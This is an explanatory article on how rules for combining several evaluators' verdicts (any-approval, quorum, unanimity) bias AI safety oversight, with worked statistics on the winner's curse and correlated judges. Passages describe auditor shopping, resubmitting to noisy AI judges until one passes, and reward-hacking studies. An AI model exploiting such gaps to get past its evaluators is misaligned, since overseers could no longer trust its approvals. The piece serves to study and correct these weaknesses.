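# When One Favorable Verdict Is Enough: Any-Approval, Quorum and Unanimity Rules in AI Oversight

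## How one favorable verdict comes to decide

Company safety teams test a new AI model before release, outside auditors examine it, and other AI models grade its answers, sometimes by the thousand. These evaluators make mistakes and disagree with one another, so any procedure that uses several of them needs a rule for turning their verdicts into one decision. Some organizations write that rule down, but often it exists only in practice, and then it depends on who can choose among the verdicts and who can see them.

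Suppose a company asks five reviewers whether a new AI system is safe enough to release. Four say no and one says yes, so the company cites the one approval and releases the system. Every reviewer may have been careful and sincere, and the company may have broken no rule if it needed only one favorable review. But the four rejections had no effect on the outcome, and additional rejections would not have changed it.

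### Judges, scores and the three rules

A *judge* is any evaluator whose verdict or score counts, such as a lab, an auditor, a human rater, a language model that grades text, or a *reward model*, which developers train on preference data to score another model's outputs. The *true value* of the thing under review is how safe or good it really is. No judge sees this directly, so each gives a *score* that estimates it. The *error* is the gap between the score and the true value. Some of it is a judge's *own error*, such as one reviewer's tendency to overrate confident prose, and some is *shared error*. For example, if none of five reviewers tests the system in Hindi, all five miss its failures in Hindi. The *approval threshold* is the lowest score at which a judge approves.

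Suppose a system's true safety is 60 on a scale of 100, the threshold for shipping is 70, and five reviewers score the system 78, 65, 61, 52 and 44. Their average score is 60, which is correct and below the threshold, so the system should not ship.

Under an *any-approval rule*, one favorable verdict is enough, so the outcome depends on the highest score. Here that is 78, and the system passes. A *unanimity rule* requires every judge to approve, so the outcome depends on the lowest score, which is 44, and the system fails. A *quorum rule* requires a minimum number of approvals. If the quorum is three of five, the outcome depends on the third-highest score, because at least three judges approve exactly when that score clears the threshold. Here it is 61, so the system fails. The any-approval and unanimity rules are quorum rules with quorums of one and five.

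In 1985 the economists Sah and Stiglitz, in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, described a "polyarchy" in which either of two decision makers may accept a project, and a project rejected by one goes to the other. In their "hierarchy" both must accept. They also described committees in which a fixed number of members must agree. A polyarchy makes more *wrong approvals*, accepting projects that should be refused, while a hierarchy makes more *wrong refusals*. Which arrangement does better depends on how common bad projects are and how serious each kind of mistake is.

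When scores are averaged, one stray judge shifts the result without deciding it. That shift can still do harm. *aipsy-judge* (2026), a paper on grading the psychological safety of chatbots, reports that one of several leading models used as judges rated a dangerous reply as exemplary when the user had the means of self-harm at hand. An any-approval rule would have made that rating the verdict, whereas an average blends it into the score.

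### Three ways a maximum arises

Few organizations would adopt a policy of obeying whichever evaluator is most favorable. Such a rule tends to arise indirectly, in one of three ways.

**Many judges score one item**, as in the case of the five reviewers. A developer that commissions the reviews also chooses among them, with considerable freedom. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), which describes practices among the industry body's member AI companies, developers may bring in outside assessors at the times and depths most likely to yield useful test results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 states that the company ran most of the evaluations in-house and that outside testers' input contributes to its launch decisions. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, its chief executive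 and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees its catastrophic-risk policy, made the final decision on which safety standard applied.

None of this amounts to an any-approval rule, since an executive who reads six reports can give the most weight to the worst one. But an outsider cannot tell from the release alone whether that happened, and often has no way to find out. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes confidentiality and publication terms for its work with outside testers, so what others learn of the testers' findings depends partly on a contract. Government review can be just as closed. An opinion piece from the Cato Institute (2026) complains that the public will not see the reasoning behind the outcomes of the White House's evaluations of frontier models. Illinois will require somewhat more disclosure. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*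 (2026) reports that from January 1, 2028, a new state law will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries. Because the developers commission the audits themselves, auditor shopping (seeking out the auditor or report that gives the answer one wants) will still be possible.

Sometimes one favorable verdict decides the outcome without anyone having picked it. If several labs could each release a model of about the same power, and each makes its own decision, the most optimistic lab decides for everyone. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. The public doesn't learn of the other labs' refusals unless the labs announce them.

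**One judge scores many items, and someone keeps the best.** The most common version is *best-of-n*: a model writes, say, sixteen answers to the same question, a reward model scores them, and a program returns the one with the highest score. The user sees only that answer and doesn't learn how the other fifteen scored. Developers do something similar when they train several variants of a model, test them all, and publish the best variant's score on a leaderboard. Readers of the leaderboard usually can't see the other scores, though the developers' staff can.

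This kind of maximum is easier to defend because the items really do differ, and the answer with the highest score is often a good one. *Valuing Winners* (2026) studies firms that test several versions of something and launch the one with the best result. It separates the question of whether the firm chose the right version from the question of how far the winner's estimate is from the truth. If a firm only wants to choose well and has launched the best version, it does not matter that the estimate is too high. The overestimate becomes a problem when somebody treats the winning score as a measurement, for example by comparing it with an approval threshold.

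A judge's general leniency does not affect the choice here, because a bias that raises every model's score by the same amount cannot change which model wins (Arbuzov, 2026, *Decision System Engineering*). Only a bias toward particular models can do that, and taking the maximum selects whichever item the judge overrates.

**The submitter sends the same item back to the judge until it passes.** By stopping at the first pass, the submitter applies an any-approval rule across repeated submissions. The earlier failures stay in the submitter's own files, and an automated judge that keeps no record of past submissions cannot detect them.

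Resubmission only works if the judge's answer varies. Arbuzov splits a judge's error into bias, which persists from case to case, and noise, which arises afresh at each judgment. Resubmitting to the same judge changes only the noise, while going to a new judge also changes the bias, except for any part the two judges share. People are noisy, and so are many AI judges. *ShellBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on everyday tasks, states that a language model acting as judge can give different verdicts on the same submission. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) describes a rerun with the same set-up that still altered some individual outcomes. It says this might matter for safety review and contractual pass thresholds, but stresses that nobody has yet tested those implications.

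The model judge in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), however, seldom changed its verdict when given identical material again, so a submitter would gain little by trying such a judge repeatedly. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) recommends treating a single run of a model judge as a preliminary estimate and shows that a majority vote over several runs is steadier. The same ten runs can therefore make a verdict more reliable if the majority decides, or less reliable if the first passing verdict does.

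### Safety scores and danger scores

So far, a high score has meant a safe system. Many evaluations instead measure danger, such as how much help a model gives to someone planning an attack or how often its answers break a safety policy. For these scores, taking the maximum is the cautious choice.

Subtracting each of the five reviewers' safety scores from 100 gives a danger score, so the lowest safety score, 44, becomes the highest danger score, 56. Suppose a reviewer raises an alarm whenever the danger score is above 30. If any single alarm stops the release, the release can go ahead only when none of the five reviewers raises one, which is the same as the unanimity rule.

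| Approvals needed to release | Alarms needed to stop | Deciding safety score | Deciding danger score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 (any-approval) | 5 | 78 | 22 | Ships |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 61 | 39 | Stopped |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 52 | 48 | Stopped |
| 5 of 5 (unanimity) | 1 | 44 | 56 | Stopped |

Engineers who design emergency shutdowns for industrial plants face the same choice. Control Engineering's *Hardware configuration of redundant safety integrated systems* compares a circuit in which either of two contacts can shut the process down with one in which both must operate. The first is safer because each contact acts as an alarm, and one alarm is enough to stop the plant. Requiring both reduces nuisance trips but makes it more likely that the plant keeps running when it should have stopped.

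AI developers also use the careful direction, at least for some tests. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models, explains that a single risk can block a release if it is both likely and severe, even when other results are good. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists a set of hacking exercises scored as "pass@12", which means the model passes if at least one of twelve attempts succeeds. This makes sense for a dangerous skill because an attacker can also try twelve times. On an ordinary coding test, the same statistic would overstate the model's ability for users who intend to ask only once.

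Erring on the side of caution causes false alarms. For multiple-choice questions on biological risk, the Future of Life Institute's list shows "consensus@32" instead, which scores the answer the model settles on across 32 tries. With only a few options per question, 32 guesses would nearly always include the right one, so counting any success would have flagged a model that knew nothing. *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the organization MLCommons, deliberately accepts a fair number of false alarms, in which safe answers are marked unsafe. A jury of AI models judges each answer, and MLCommons chose how to combine the verdicts mainly to keep unsafe answers from passing as safe. Its other priority was repeatable results. MLCommons softens the effect of the strict jury by grading most systems against reference systems that faced the same jury. It also keeps the exact combining rule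 secret so that developers cannot tune their models to it.

Taking the maximum score can therefore be cautious or lax, depending on what the score measures. Likewise, a rule that any one judge is enough is lax when the judge can grant permission and strict when the judge can only withhold it.

### Why honest judges still give a biased outcome

The any-approval rule would produce too many approvals even if every reviewer were careful and impartial. The fifth reviewer, who gave 78 to a system worth 60, may have been careless or may have wanted more work from the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that even an auditor whose fee does not depend on the result might feel that future contracts do.

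Suppose five honest reviewers each err upward as often and as far as downward, so that each reviewer's scores average out to the truth over a hundred systems. If the highest score always decides, a downward error makes no difference because another reviewer's higher score takes over, but an upward error may well become the highest score and decide the case. The errors that affect decisions are therefore mostly upward. Removing any one reviewer would not help much, because another will err upward on the next system.

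*The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) retells the classic example from three petroleum engineers, who in 1971 described oil companies bidding for the drilling rights to one piece of land. The rights are worth the same to every bidder, and each company's experts estimate that value without bias. Some estimates are far too high and some too low. The company with the highest estimate tends to bid the most and win, and then it finds less oil than its experts expected.

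The effect also occurs outside auctions. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that anyone who picks the option with the best estimated value should expect disappointment, even when every estimate is unbiased, because picking this way favors estimates that are too high. Arbuzov describes the extreme case, in which judges differ only by noise and the winner is always the one with the largest error.

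Disagreement among reviewers causes the effect. Five reviewers who always gave the same score would produce the same result under any rule, though they might all be wrong. The effect reverses when every reviewer must approve, because the harshest one then decides, and honest reviewers will stop systems that deserved to pass.

A judge who was aware of this effect could allow for it. Thaler notes that a rational bidder asks what the land is worth given that every rival thought it worth less, and bids lower as the number of rivals grows. An AI reviewer whom a company asks for a frank opinion has no reason to make that adjustment and may not know that there are four others. A customer who sees only the approval is in a worse position, because to judge how much less to trust it, they would need to know how many reviewers the company asked and how widely such reviewers tend to disagree.

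## How far each rule shifts the deciding score

With a few assumptions about the reviewers' errors, a customer can calculate how far to discount a lone approval. The calculation starts by splitting each judge's score into three parts:

score = true value + shared error + own error

The true value and the shared error are the same for every judge on the panel, so the scores rank in the same order as the judges' own errors. Under a q-of-n rule, the q-th highest score decides, and it equals the true value plus the shared error plus the q-th highest own error.

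The *overstatement* is the average amount by which the deciding score exceeds the true value. It is the sum of the average shared error, which is the same under every rule, and the average of the q-th highest own error, which depends on the rule. The second term is positive when one approval is enough and negative when every judge must approve.

### From two judges to a hundred

In the simplest case, each judge's own errors are independent of the others', average zero, and follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with the same standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. About two-thirds of normal errors lie within one standard deviation of zero, and about 2 percent lie more than two standard deviations above it.

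Statisticians call the q-th highest of n random values an order statistic. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022), a post on John D. Cook's mathematics blog, gives a formula for its average:

E(q, n) = n! / ((q − 1)! (n − q)!) × ∫ x (1 − Φ(x))^(q − 1) Φ(x)^(n − q) φ(x) dx

Here φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the chance that an error falls below x. For one judge's error at x to be the q-th highest, q − 1 judges must err higher and n − q must err lower, which explains the two powers. The factorials count the ways of assigning the judges to those places. The integral has no simple solution for most panels, so a computer evaluates it numerically. For five judges it gives these values:

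| Approvals needed | Average shift, in standard deviations of own error | Average deciding score if the true value is 60 and the standard deviation is 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 (any-approval) | +1.16 | 75 |
| 2 of 5 | +0.50 | 66 |
| 3 of 5 | 0 | 60 |
| 4 of 5 | −0.50 | 54 |
| 5 of 5 (unanimity) | −1.16 | 45 |

The last column uses the imaginary AI system with a true safety of 60, which its five reviewers scored 78, 65, 61, 52 and 44. These scores have a standard deviation of about 13 points and are close to the averages in the table, so the 78 is not unusual. A customer who knew that the company had asked five such reviewers and quoted the highest score would subtract 15 points, leaving 63, which is below the shipping threshold of 70. If the company had asked only one reviewer, the customer would subtract nothing.

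Larger panels stretch the extremes further apart:

| Judges | One approval needed | Two needed | Three needed | All needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.56 | −0.56 | n/a | −0.56 |
| 3 | +0.85 | 0 | −0.85 | −0.85 |
| 5 | +1.16 | +0.50 | 0 | −1.16 |
| 10 | +1.54 | +1.00 | +0.66 | −1.54 |
| 20 | +1.87 | +1.41 | +1.13 | −1.87 |
| 100 | +2.51 | +2.15 | +1.95 | −2.51 |

A quorum of a fixed number of approvals becomes laxer as the panel grows. Requiring two approvals out of twenty shifts the deciding score by +1.41, more than requiring one out of five. A quorum set as a share of the panel is more stable. Requiring approval from 40 percent of the judges shifts the score by +0.50 with five judges, +0.38 with ten and +0.31 with twenty, and the shift approaches about +0.25 for very large panels.

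Under the any-approval rule, the first few extra judges shift the deciding score the most. Adding a second judge raises the shift by 0.56, while going from 100 judges to 200 raises it by only 0.24. It takes about 60 judges to double the shift that five produce.

The growth is slow because large normal errors are rare. The chance that an error exceeds a height t falls off roughly as e^(−t²/2), so a panel of n judges has about n × e^(−t²/2) errors above that height. The highest error tends to lie near the point where this number drops to one, and solving for t gives √(2 log n), where log is the natural logarithm. This is an upper limit on the average highest error, and a loose one for panels of the size organizations use. It gives 1.79 for five judges, where the true average is 1.16, and 3.03 for a hundred, where it is 2.51. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a guide on Gwern.net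 that compares a dozen methods, calls the limit "hopelessly inaccurate in small samples" and recommends a table of exact values.

### When the judges make the same mistakes

Judges rarely err independently. Two language models trained on much the same text, for example, are likely to share some mistakes. *Correlation* measures how closely judges' errors match. It is 0 when one judge's error doesn't help predict another's. The judges here are equally noisy, so a correlation of 1 means they always make the same error.

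A constant shared error, such as a whole panel overrating every system by the same amount, shifts the deciding score equally under every rule, so a stricter quorum does not remove it. If the five reviewers had all scored the system 27 points higher, the lowest score would have been 71, and all five would have approved a system whose true safety was still 60.

Other shared errors vary from one system to the next. If each judge's total error has a standard deviation of 1 and any two judges' errors have correlation ρ, then the error they share accounts for a fraction ρ of the variance (the standard deviation squared). Each judge's independent error accounts for the remaining 1 − ρ, so its standard deviation is √(1 − ρ). *The graph alignment problem* (2024), a mathematical work on matching two networks, uses this split to write the maximum of equally correlated normal variables as a common part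 plus a scaled-down maximum of independent ones. The common part averages zero, so the expected shift at every rank is the value in the tables multiplied by √(1 − ρ). Owen and Steck (1962), in *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution*, showed how to obtain the averages at any equal correlation from those for independent errors.

At a correlation of 0.75, √(1 − ρ) is one half, so the any-approval shift for five judges falls from +1.16 to +0.58, and the unanimity shift goes from −1.16 to −0.58. At a correlation of 0.9, the shifts are +0.37 and −0.37, and at 1 both are zero.

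Similarity among judges therefore reduces the harm of an any-approval rule, because a company that asks five near-copies of one reviewer is unlikely to find one that approves when the others don't. Similarity also takes away the protection of a unanimity rule. A regulator who requires five approvals relies on at least one reviewer to notice what the others missed, and near-copies seldom do.

Even when the overstatement is smaller, the verdict can still be inaccurate, because the error the judges share moves the deciding score up or down from case to case. The root-mean-square error is 1.00 for a single judge. With five independent judges, it is 1.34 under the any-approval rule and 0.54 when three must approve. When the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.75, it falls to 1.10 under the any-approval rule and rises to 0.91 under the majority rule. Correlated errors therefore hurt the majority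 rule most, removing most of its advantage over a single judge.

These figures assume that every pair of judges is equally alike, but on real panels some pairs can be more alike than others. If three of the five judges are copies of one model that always give the same score, the deciding score under an any-approval rule is the highest of only three distinct scores, and the shift falls to +0.85. A three-of-five quorum has no average shift, but the copies alone determine the result because their shared score is always the third-highest.

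Anyone who can see all the scores can estimate the shift that the rule causes, even without knowing the correlation. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show that judges disagree because of their individual errors, not because of an error they all share. If no judge is consistently more lenient than the others, the spread of their scores measures only these individual errors, which is all the tables require. The five reviewers' standard deviation of 13 was therefore enough to correct the 78.

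The shared error is harder to find. Afrin and Shihab prove that no one can identify it from scores alone, because raising an answer's supposed true value and lowering every judge's error by the same amount leaves all the scores unchanged. To separate the true value from the shared error, an organization needs an outside reference, such as test cases with known answers.

If the organization uses a stronger AI model as the reference, that model's mistakes affect every judge's estimated error and look exactly like mistakes the judges share. Afrin and Shihab suggest comparing results from two references with unrelated errors, such as an exact checking program and a model from outside the panel.

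### Arbuzov's model of fallible judges

Arbuzov's *Decision System Engineering* extends this reasoning to whole procedures, such as hiring pipelines, conference review and AI leaderboards. Each judge in the model sees an item's true chance of success, plus that judge's lasting bias and fresh noise. The model adds these together in log-odds, which keeps the resulting probability between 0 and 1. Part of the bias is common to all judges, part is common to the members of one panel, and the rest is specific to each judge. In this section's formula, the shared error corresponds to the bias that the panel's members have in common, and each judge's own error combines their individual bias with the noise.

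A procedure in this model passes the judgments through one or more steps, each of which averages them, takes the highest, compares them with a threshold, or ranks the items. Each kind of step has its own law. For averaging, if k judges have errors with variance σ² and correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / k)

Adding judges shrinks only the second term. The *effective number of judges*, meaning the number of independent judges whose average would be equally accurate, is k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ). By this formula, five judges with a correlation of 0.75 are as accurate as 1.25 independent ones. Arbuzov gives a more extreme case of twelve judges whose biases have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging their scores reduces bias only about as much as averaging 1.1 independent judges would, but it cuts noise to 0.29 of one judge's. The average therefore looks steady from one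 round to the next but is nearly as biased as a single judge's score.

The maximum law gives the any-approval column of the larger table. If N judges with the same bias score one item, the highest score overstates it by the standard deviation of their noise times the average maximum of N standard normal errors. A partial remedy is for each judge to first average k independent readings of the item. This divides the overstatement by √k, so four readings each would halve it. When a jury's average scores decide a leaderboard, both laws apply, and adding jurors doesn't reduce the part of the overstatement that comes from errors they share.

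Arbuzov presents both laws as established results and the way of linking them as the contribution. The judges in the model do not communicate, learn or act strategically. The model can represent a panel that talks before it votes only as a more correlated panel, and it cannot represent a reviewer who lowers a score because the company will quote the highest one. No one has yet estimated the bias terms from a real panel.

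The paper offers mechanisms for 31 known patterns but compares the sizes of its predictions with measurements only for peer review. In two experiments, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two separate committees review the same papers. In 2014, one committee rejected 49.5 percent of the papers that the other accepted, and Arbuzov's model gives 48.1 percent. However, the model takes the correlation between the committees' scores from the experiment, and the uncertainty in that correlation means the model could give anything from 44 to 52 percent. The comparison also tests only averaging followed by a cutoff and not the maximum law, so the numbers for any-approval panels follow from the model's assumptions and still need checking against real panels.

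### The optimizer's curse and how to correct it

The same arithmetic applies when one judge scores many items and someone keeps the best. Smith and Winkler introduced the name *optimizer's curse* for this situation. In their simplest example, reproduced on the Effective Altruism Forum's page *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate is unbiased with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a person who picks that option and trusts its estimate will be disappointed by 0.85 on average.

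Differences between the options' true values reduce the expected disappointment, though more slowly than the original article reported. In their *Correction to* the article, Smith and Winkler (2007) traced the mistake to their simulation. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 rather than 0.22, and when they are two standard deviations apart, it is 0.21 rather than 0.05. Choosing the highest estimate finds the best option 73 percent of the time in the first case and 92 percent in the second, so a choice can be quite reliable even when the winning estimate is clearly too high.

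Arbuzov gives a formula for how much the winning score overstates an option's true value when the true values themselves follow a normal distribution. The overstatement is √(1 − λ) times what it would be if all the options were equally good, where λ is the scores' *reliability*, the share of their variance that comes from true differences in quality. If half the variance comes from true differences, the best of ten scores overstates its item's value by 1.09 standard deviations of error, compared with 1.54 for ten equally good items.

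Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat a score as evidence that adjusts an earlier expectation. The decision maker begins with a *prior*, a description of how good such options usually are, and pulls each score toward the prior's average:

corrected estimate = prior average + λ × (score − prior average)

Here λ is the variance of the true values divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance. Noisier scores have a lower λ and move further, an adjustment statisticians call *shrinkage*.

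For example, a developer's past model variants might have averaged 50, with true values that vary by a standard deviation of 10. Variant A scores 78 on a short test whose error also has a standard deviation of 10, so λ is 0.5 and the corrected estimate is 64. Variant B scores 70 on a longer test whose error has a standard deviation of 5, so λ is 0.8 and the corrected estimate is 66. The developer should prefer B despite its lower score. If both variants had taken the same test, shrinkage would have lowered both estimates without changing their order.

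If the prior and error variance are correct, this correction eliminates the average disappointment, and the developer does not need to know how many variants competed. A's luck is independent of the other variants' luck, so 64 is the best estimate for A whether it beat one rival or fifty.

*SAGE* (2026) applies shrinkage to a method that repeatedly tests new prompts for an AI system and adopts the one with the largest measured gain. Multiplying the winners' measured gains gives a total improvement of 29.4 percent, which the paper describes as optimistically biased, so it shrinks each round's gain according to its standard error. The correction was substantial because the measurement noise was larger than the spread of the true gains.

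In practice the prior is often the weak point. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues at Meta (2025) caution in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that Bayesian corrections are sensitive to the choice of prior, perhaps most of all after selection. Their method estimates the prior from past experiments and adjusts the amount of shrinkage to each new experiment. In a fuller account, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) report that it reduced bias more than existing methods, both in simulations and on Meta's own experiments, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong. Shrinkage removes only part of a bias that raises all the scores alike, and none of it if the prior came from past scores with the same bias.

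When the size of the error is hard to estimate, a developer can apply a rougher penalty. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) lower a reward model's score for answers that look unlike the language model's typical answers, because the reward model is least reliable on those. They tested this on a set of grade-school mathematics problems, with 512 answers to each problem written by a language model. The highest-scoring answer was correct 71.5 percent of the time without the penalty and 81.1 percent of the time with it. Unlike the formula above, the penalty is meant to improve the choice and does not give an unbiased estimate of the winner's quality. This difference matters because, as *Valuing Winners* shows, the best correction depends on the decision maker's objective.

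A developer with enough data can do without a prior. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) describes the usual approach: choose using one part of the data, then evaluate the choice on a part held back. This is a form of *fresh re-scoring*. Errors in the held-back data played no role in the choice, so they are as likely to lower the winner's score as to raise it, but the choice is then based on less data.

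### Why the auction version needs a different correction

In the winner's curse, bidders at an auction all estimate the value of the same thing, such as drilling rights to one piece of land, while in the optimizer's curse, one decision maker compares different options. Despite this difference, Bastani and colleagues treat the two as forms of the same failure.

The two cases need different corrections. A developer comparing variants has no reason to think less of variant A because variant B scored low. But when five companies estimate the value of one oil field, the four lower estimates are evidence about the field the winner bought. If the winner only shrinks its own estimate toward a prior, it ignores that evidence and will still overpay on average.

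In an any-approval panel, as in the auction, the highest value decides the outcome. For a customer with no prior expectation about the system, a score of 78 from a single reviewer supports an estimate of 78, but a 78 that is the highest of five scores supports an estimate of about 63. Shrinking the score based on one reviewer's error would give the same estimate in both cases.

### Extreme errors and unreliable judges

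The tables are too optimistic if very large errors are more common than in a normal distribution. Afrin and Shihab's upper limit on overstatement, which grows with the square root of a logarithm, requires errors with tails no heavier than normal. If the chance of an error above t falls only as 1/t³, the expected highest error grows roughly as the cube root of the number of judges, so each eightfold increase in judges roughly doubles it. With normal errors, going from 10 judges to 80 raises the expected highest error by 58 percent, from 1.54 to 2.43, and each further eightfold increase raises it by a smaller percentage.

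AI judges may well make errors of this kind. One model judge, for example, rated a chatbot's dangerous reply as exemplary. Requiring a second approval helps a great deal as long as the judges' extreme errors are independent, because two judges must then make such an error on the same item. Extreme errors also make the shrinkage formula less effective, because it pulls every score back by the same proportion. When these errors are common, an extremely high score is more likely to be a mistake than a sign of exceptional quality, so it should be pulled back by a larger proportion than a moderately high one.

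When judges differ in reliability, the noisiest are also the most likely to set the winning score. Arbuzov computes a contest among ten unbiased bidders whose noise ranges from 0.2 to 1.1 in log-odds. The noisiest bidder wins 20.5 percent of the time and the most precise wins 0.85 percent, whereas each would win 10 percent if all were equally noisy. The winner's average overestimate also rises with its noise, from 0.30 when the most precise bidder wins to 1.41 when the noisiest does. A bidder with perfect knowledge facing nine noisy rivals wins only when all nine err low, about once in 512 contests.

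Under an any-approval rule, then, the least reliable judge on the panel tends to decide the outcome. Adding one excellent reviewer changes little, because a worse reviewer will usually give a higher score. If some judges are also consistently more lenient than others, they too will tend to decide, and will keep doing so in later cases. Under unanimity, the noisiest judge is most likely to give the lowest score, and so to block a system that more careful reviewers would have approved.

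## Which rule costs least when judges vote yes or no

Many judges give only a yes or a no. Even when judges give scores, someone eventually has to decide whether to release the system. So we should compare rules by how often they lead to the wrong decision and how serious those mistakes are.

Sah and Stiglitz built their theory of organizations on yes-or-no votes. In their model, every project is either good or bad. A judge approves a good project with probability p₁ and a bad one with a lower probability p₂, and reports only the verdict.

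### Two judges and the split decision

Suppose each of two judges approves a certain kind of project with probability p. In a polyarchy, where either judge can accept it, the first judge does so with probability p. If the first refuses, the second may still approve, so the chance of acceptance is

p + (1 − p) × p = p(2 − p)

In a hierarchy both judges must approve, so a project that each judge independently approves with probability p is accepted with probability p². Suppose each judge approves 90 percent of good projects and 10 percent of bad ones. The polyarchy, where one approval is enough, accepts 19 percent of the bad projects and rejects 1 percent of the good ones. The hierarchy accepts 1 percent of the bad projects and rejects 19 percent of the good ones.

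The two chances of acceptance differ by 2p(1 − p), which is the probability that the judges disagree. The rules give different outcomes only when one judge approves and the other refuses, so choosing a rule amounts to choosing what to do with a split decision. Sah and Stiglitz show that the polyarchy does better when projects with split verdicts are worth accepting on average, which means that

share good × gain from a good project × p₁(1 − p₁) > share bad × loss from a bad project × p₂(1 − p₂)

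If good and bad projects are equally common, and the gain from one equals the loss from the other, the condition reduces to p₁ + p₂ < 1, as Sah and Stiglitz (1984) found in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*. One approval should be enough if a judge is less likely to approve a bad project than to refuse a good one, because such a strict judge's approval is stronger evidence than its refusal. If the judges are lenient, a refusal is the stronger evidence, so both should have to approve.

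### Five reviewers under every quorum

Suppose five reviewers vote independently, and each approves 10 percent of bad systems and 90 percent of good ones. All five reject a bad system with probability 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, so at least one approves it 41 percent of the time. The same calculation gives the rest of the table.

| Approvals needed | Wrong approvals (share of bad systems that pass) | Wrong refusals (share of good systems stopped) |
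|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 (any-approval) | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.046% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.046% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 (unanimity) | 0.001% | 41% |

A single reviewer would make each kind of mistake 10 percent of the time. Quorums of two, three and four make both kinds less often. The any-approval and unanimity rules each nearly eliminate one kind but make the other four times as common as with a single reviewer.

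### Finding the best quorum

The best quorum depends on how much more likely a given number of approvals is for a good system than for a bad one. The probability that a particular set of *a* reviewers approves and the other 5 − *a* refuse is 0.9ᵃ × 0.1⁵⁻ᵃ for a good system and 0.1ᵃ × 0.9⁵⁻ᵃ for a bad one. Dividing the first by the second gives the *likelihood ratio*, 9²ᵃ⁻⁵. Three approvals out of five are 9 times as likely for a good system as for a bad one, and four are 729 times as likely.

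The organization must weigh this evidence against how common bad systems are and what the mistakes cost. Let

K = (share bad × cost of a wrong approval) / (share good × cost of a wrong refusal)

Approving a system that has received *a* approvals has a lower expected cost than rejecting it when 9²ᵃ⁻⁵ is greater than K. The best quorum is the smallest *a* that meets this condition. Sah (1991) describes it in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* as the smallest number of approvals at which a project's expected profit, given its votes, is positive.

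| Best quorum | Range of K | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1/59,049 to 1/729 | 0.1% of systems bad, equal costs (K = 1/999) |
| 2 of 5 | 1/729 to 1/9 | 5% bad, equal costs (K = 1/19) |
| 3 of 5 | 1/9 to 9 | Half bad, equal costs (K = 1) |
| 4 of 5 | 9 to 729 | 10% bad, a wrong approval costs 1,000 times as much (K = 111) |
| 5 of 5 | 729 to 59,049 | 10% bad, a wrong approval costs 10,000 times as much (K = 1,111) |

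Below this range the organization should approve everything, and above it refuse everything, whatever the reviewers say.

The any-approval rule makes the fewest mistakes in the first example because bad systems are rare. One approval against four refusals is 729 times as likely for a bad system as for a good one, but good systems are 999 times as common, so a system with that vote is still more likely to be good. Among a million systems, the any-approval rule makes about 420 mistakes, a quorum of two makes 541, and a majority rule makes about 8,560, nearly all of them refusals of good systems. Approving everything without review would cause 1,000 mistakes.

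Choosing the wrong quorum can greatly increase losses when a wrong approval is much worse than a wrong refusal. Suppose 100 of 1,000 systems are bad, and a wrong refusal counts as one unit of loss and a wrong approval as 1,000. The average total loss is then 119 units with a quorum of four, 370 with unanimity, 864 with a majority, and about 41,000 with the any-approval rule.

The share of bad systems may depend on the rule. Sah and Stiglitz point out that people develop the kinds of projects that an organization is likely to accept. A company that measured its share of bad systems under a strict rule could therefore underestimate the share after relaxing the rule.

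When reviewers are more prone to one mistake than the other, each approval multiplies the likelihood ratio by p₁/p₂, and each refusal multiplies it by (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₂). Suppose K is 1 and five lenient reviewers each approve 99 percent of good systems and 40 percent of bad ones. An approval multiplies the ratio by about 2.5, but a refusal divides it by 60, so one refusal outweighs four approvals and unanimity is best. If the five reviewers are instead strict and approve 60 percent of good systems and 1 percent of bad ones, one approval outweighs four refusals and the any-approval rule is best.

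### Larger panels and cheaper reviews

When both kinds of mistake are equally likely, the likelihood ratio depends only on the margin, which is approvals minus refusals. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) considers 14 independent AI advisers who are each right 70 percent of the time. If they split eight to six, the majority is right 84.5 percent of the time. Two such advisers who agree are right just as often, because their margin is also two.

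The required margin stays the same as a panel grows. At K = 111, a panel of five must approve by at least four votes to one, and a panel of fifteen by at least nine to six, so the quorum falls from 80 percent of the panel to 60 percent. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) proves more generally that when the two mistakes are equally likely, the best quorum rises by one for every two members added and moves closer to a simple majority.

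Reviews also cost money, and this can favor the extreme rules. A committee in which everyone votes at once always needs five reviews. A polyarchy that consults its reviewers one at a time can stop at the first approval, and a hierarchy can stop at the first refusal. By Sah and Stiglitz's formulas, if 90 percent of systems are good, the polyarchy needs 1.4 reviews per system on average and the hierarchy 3.8. If 90 percent are bad, the polyarchy needs 3.8 and the hierarchy 1.4.

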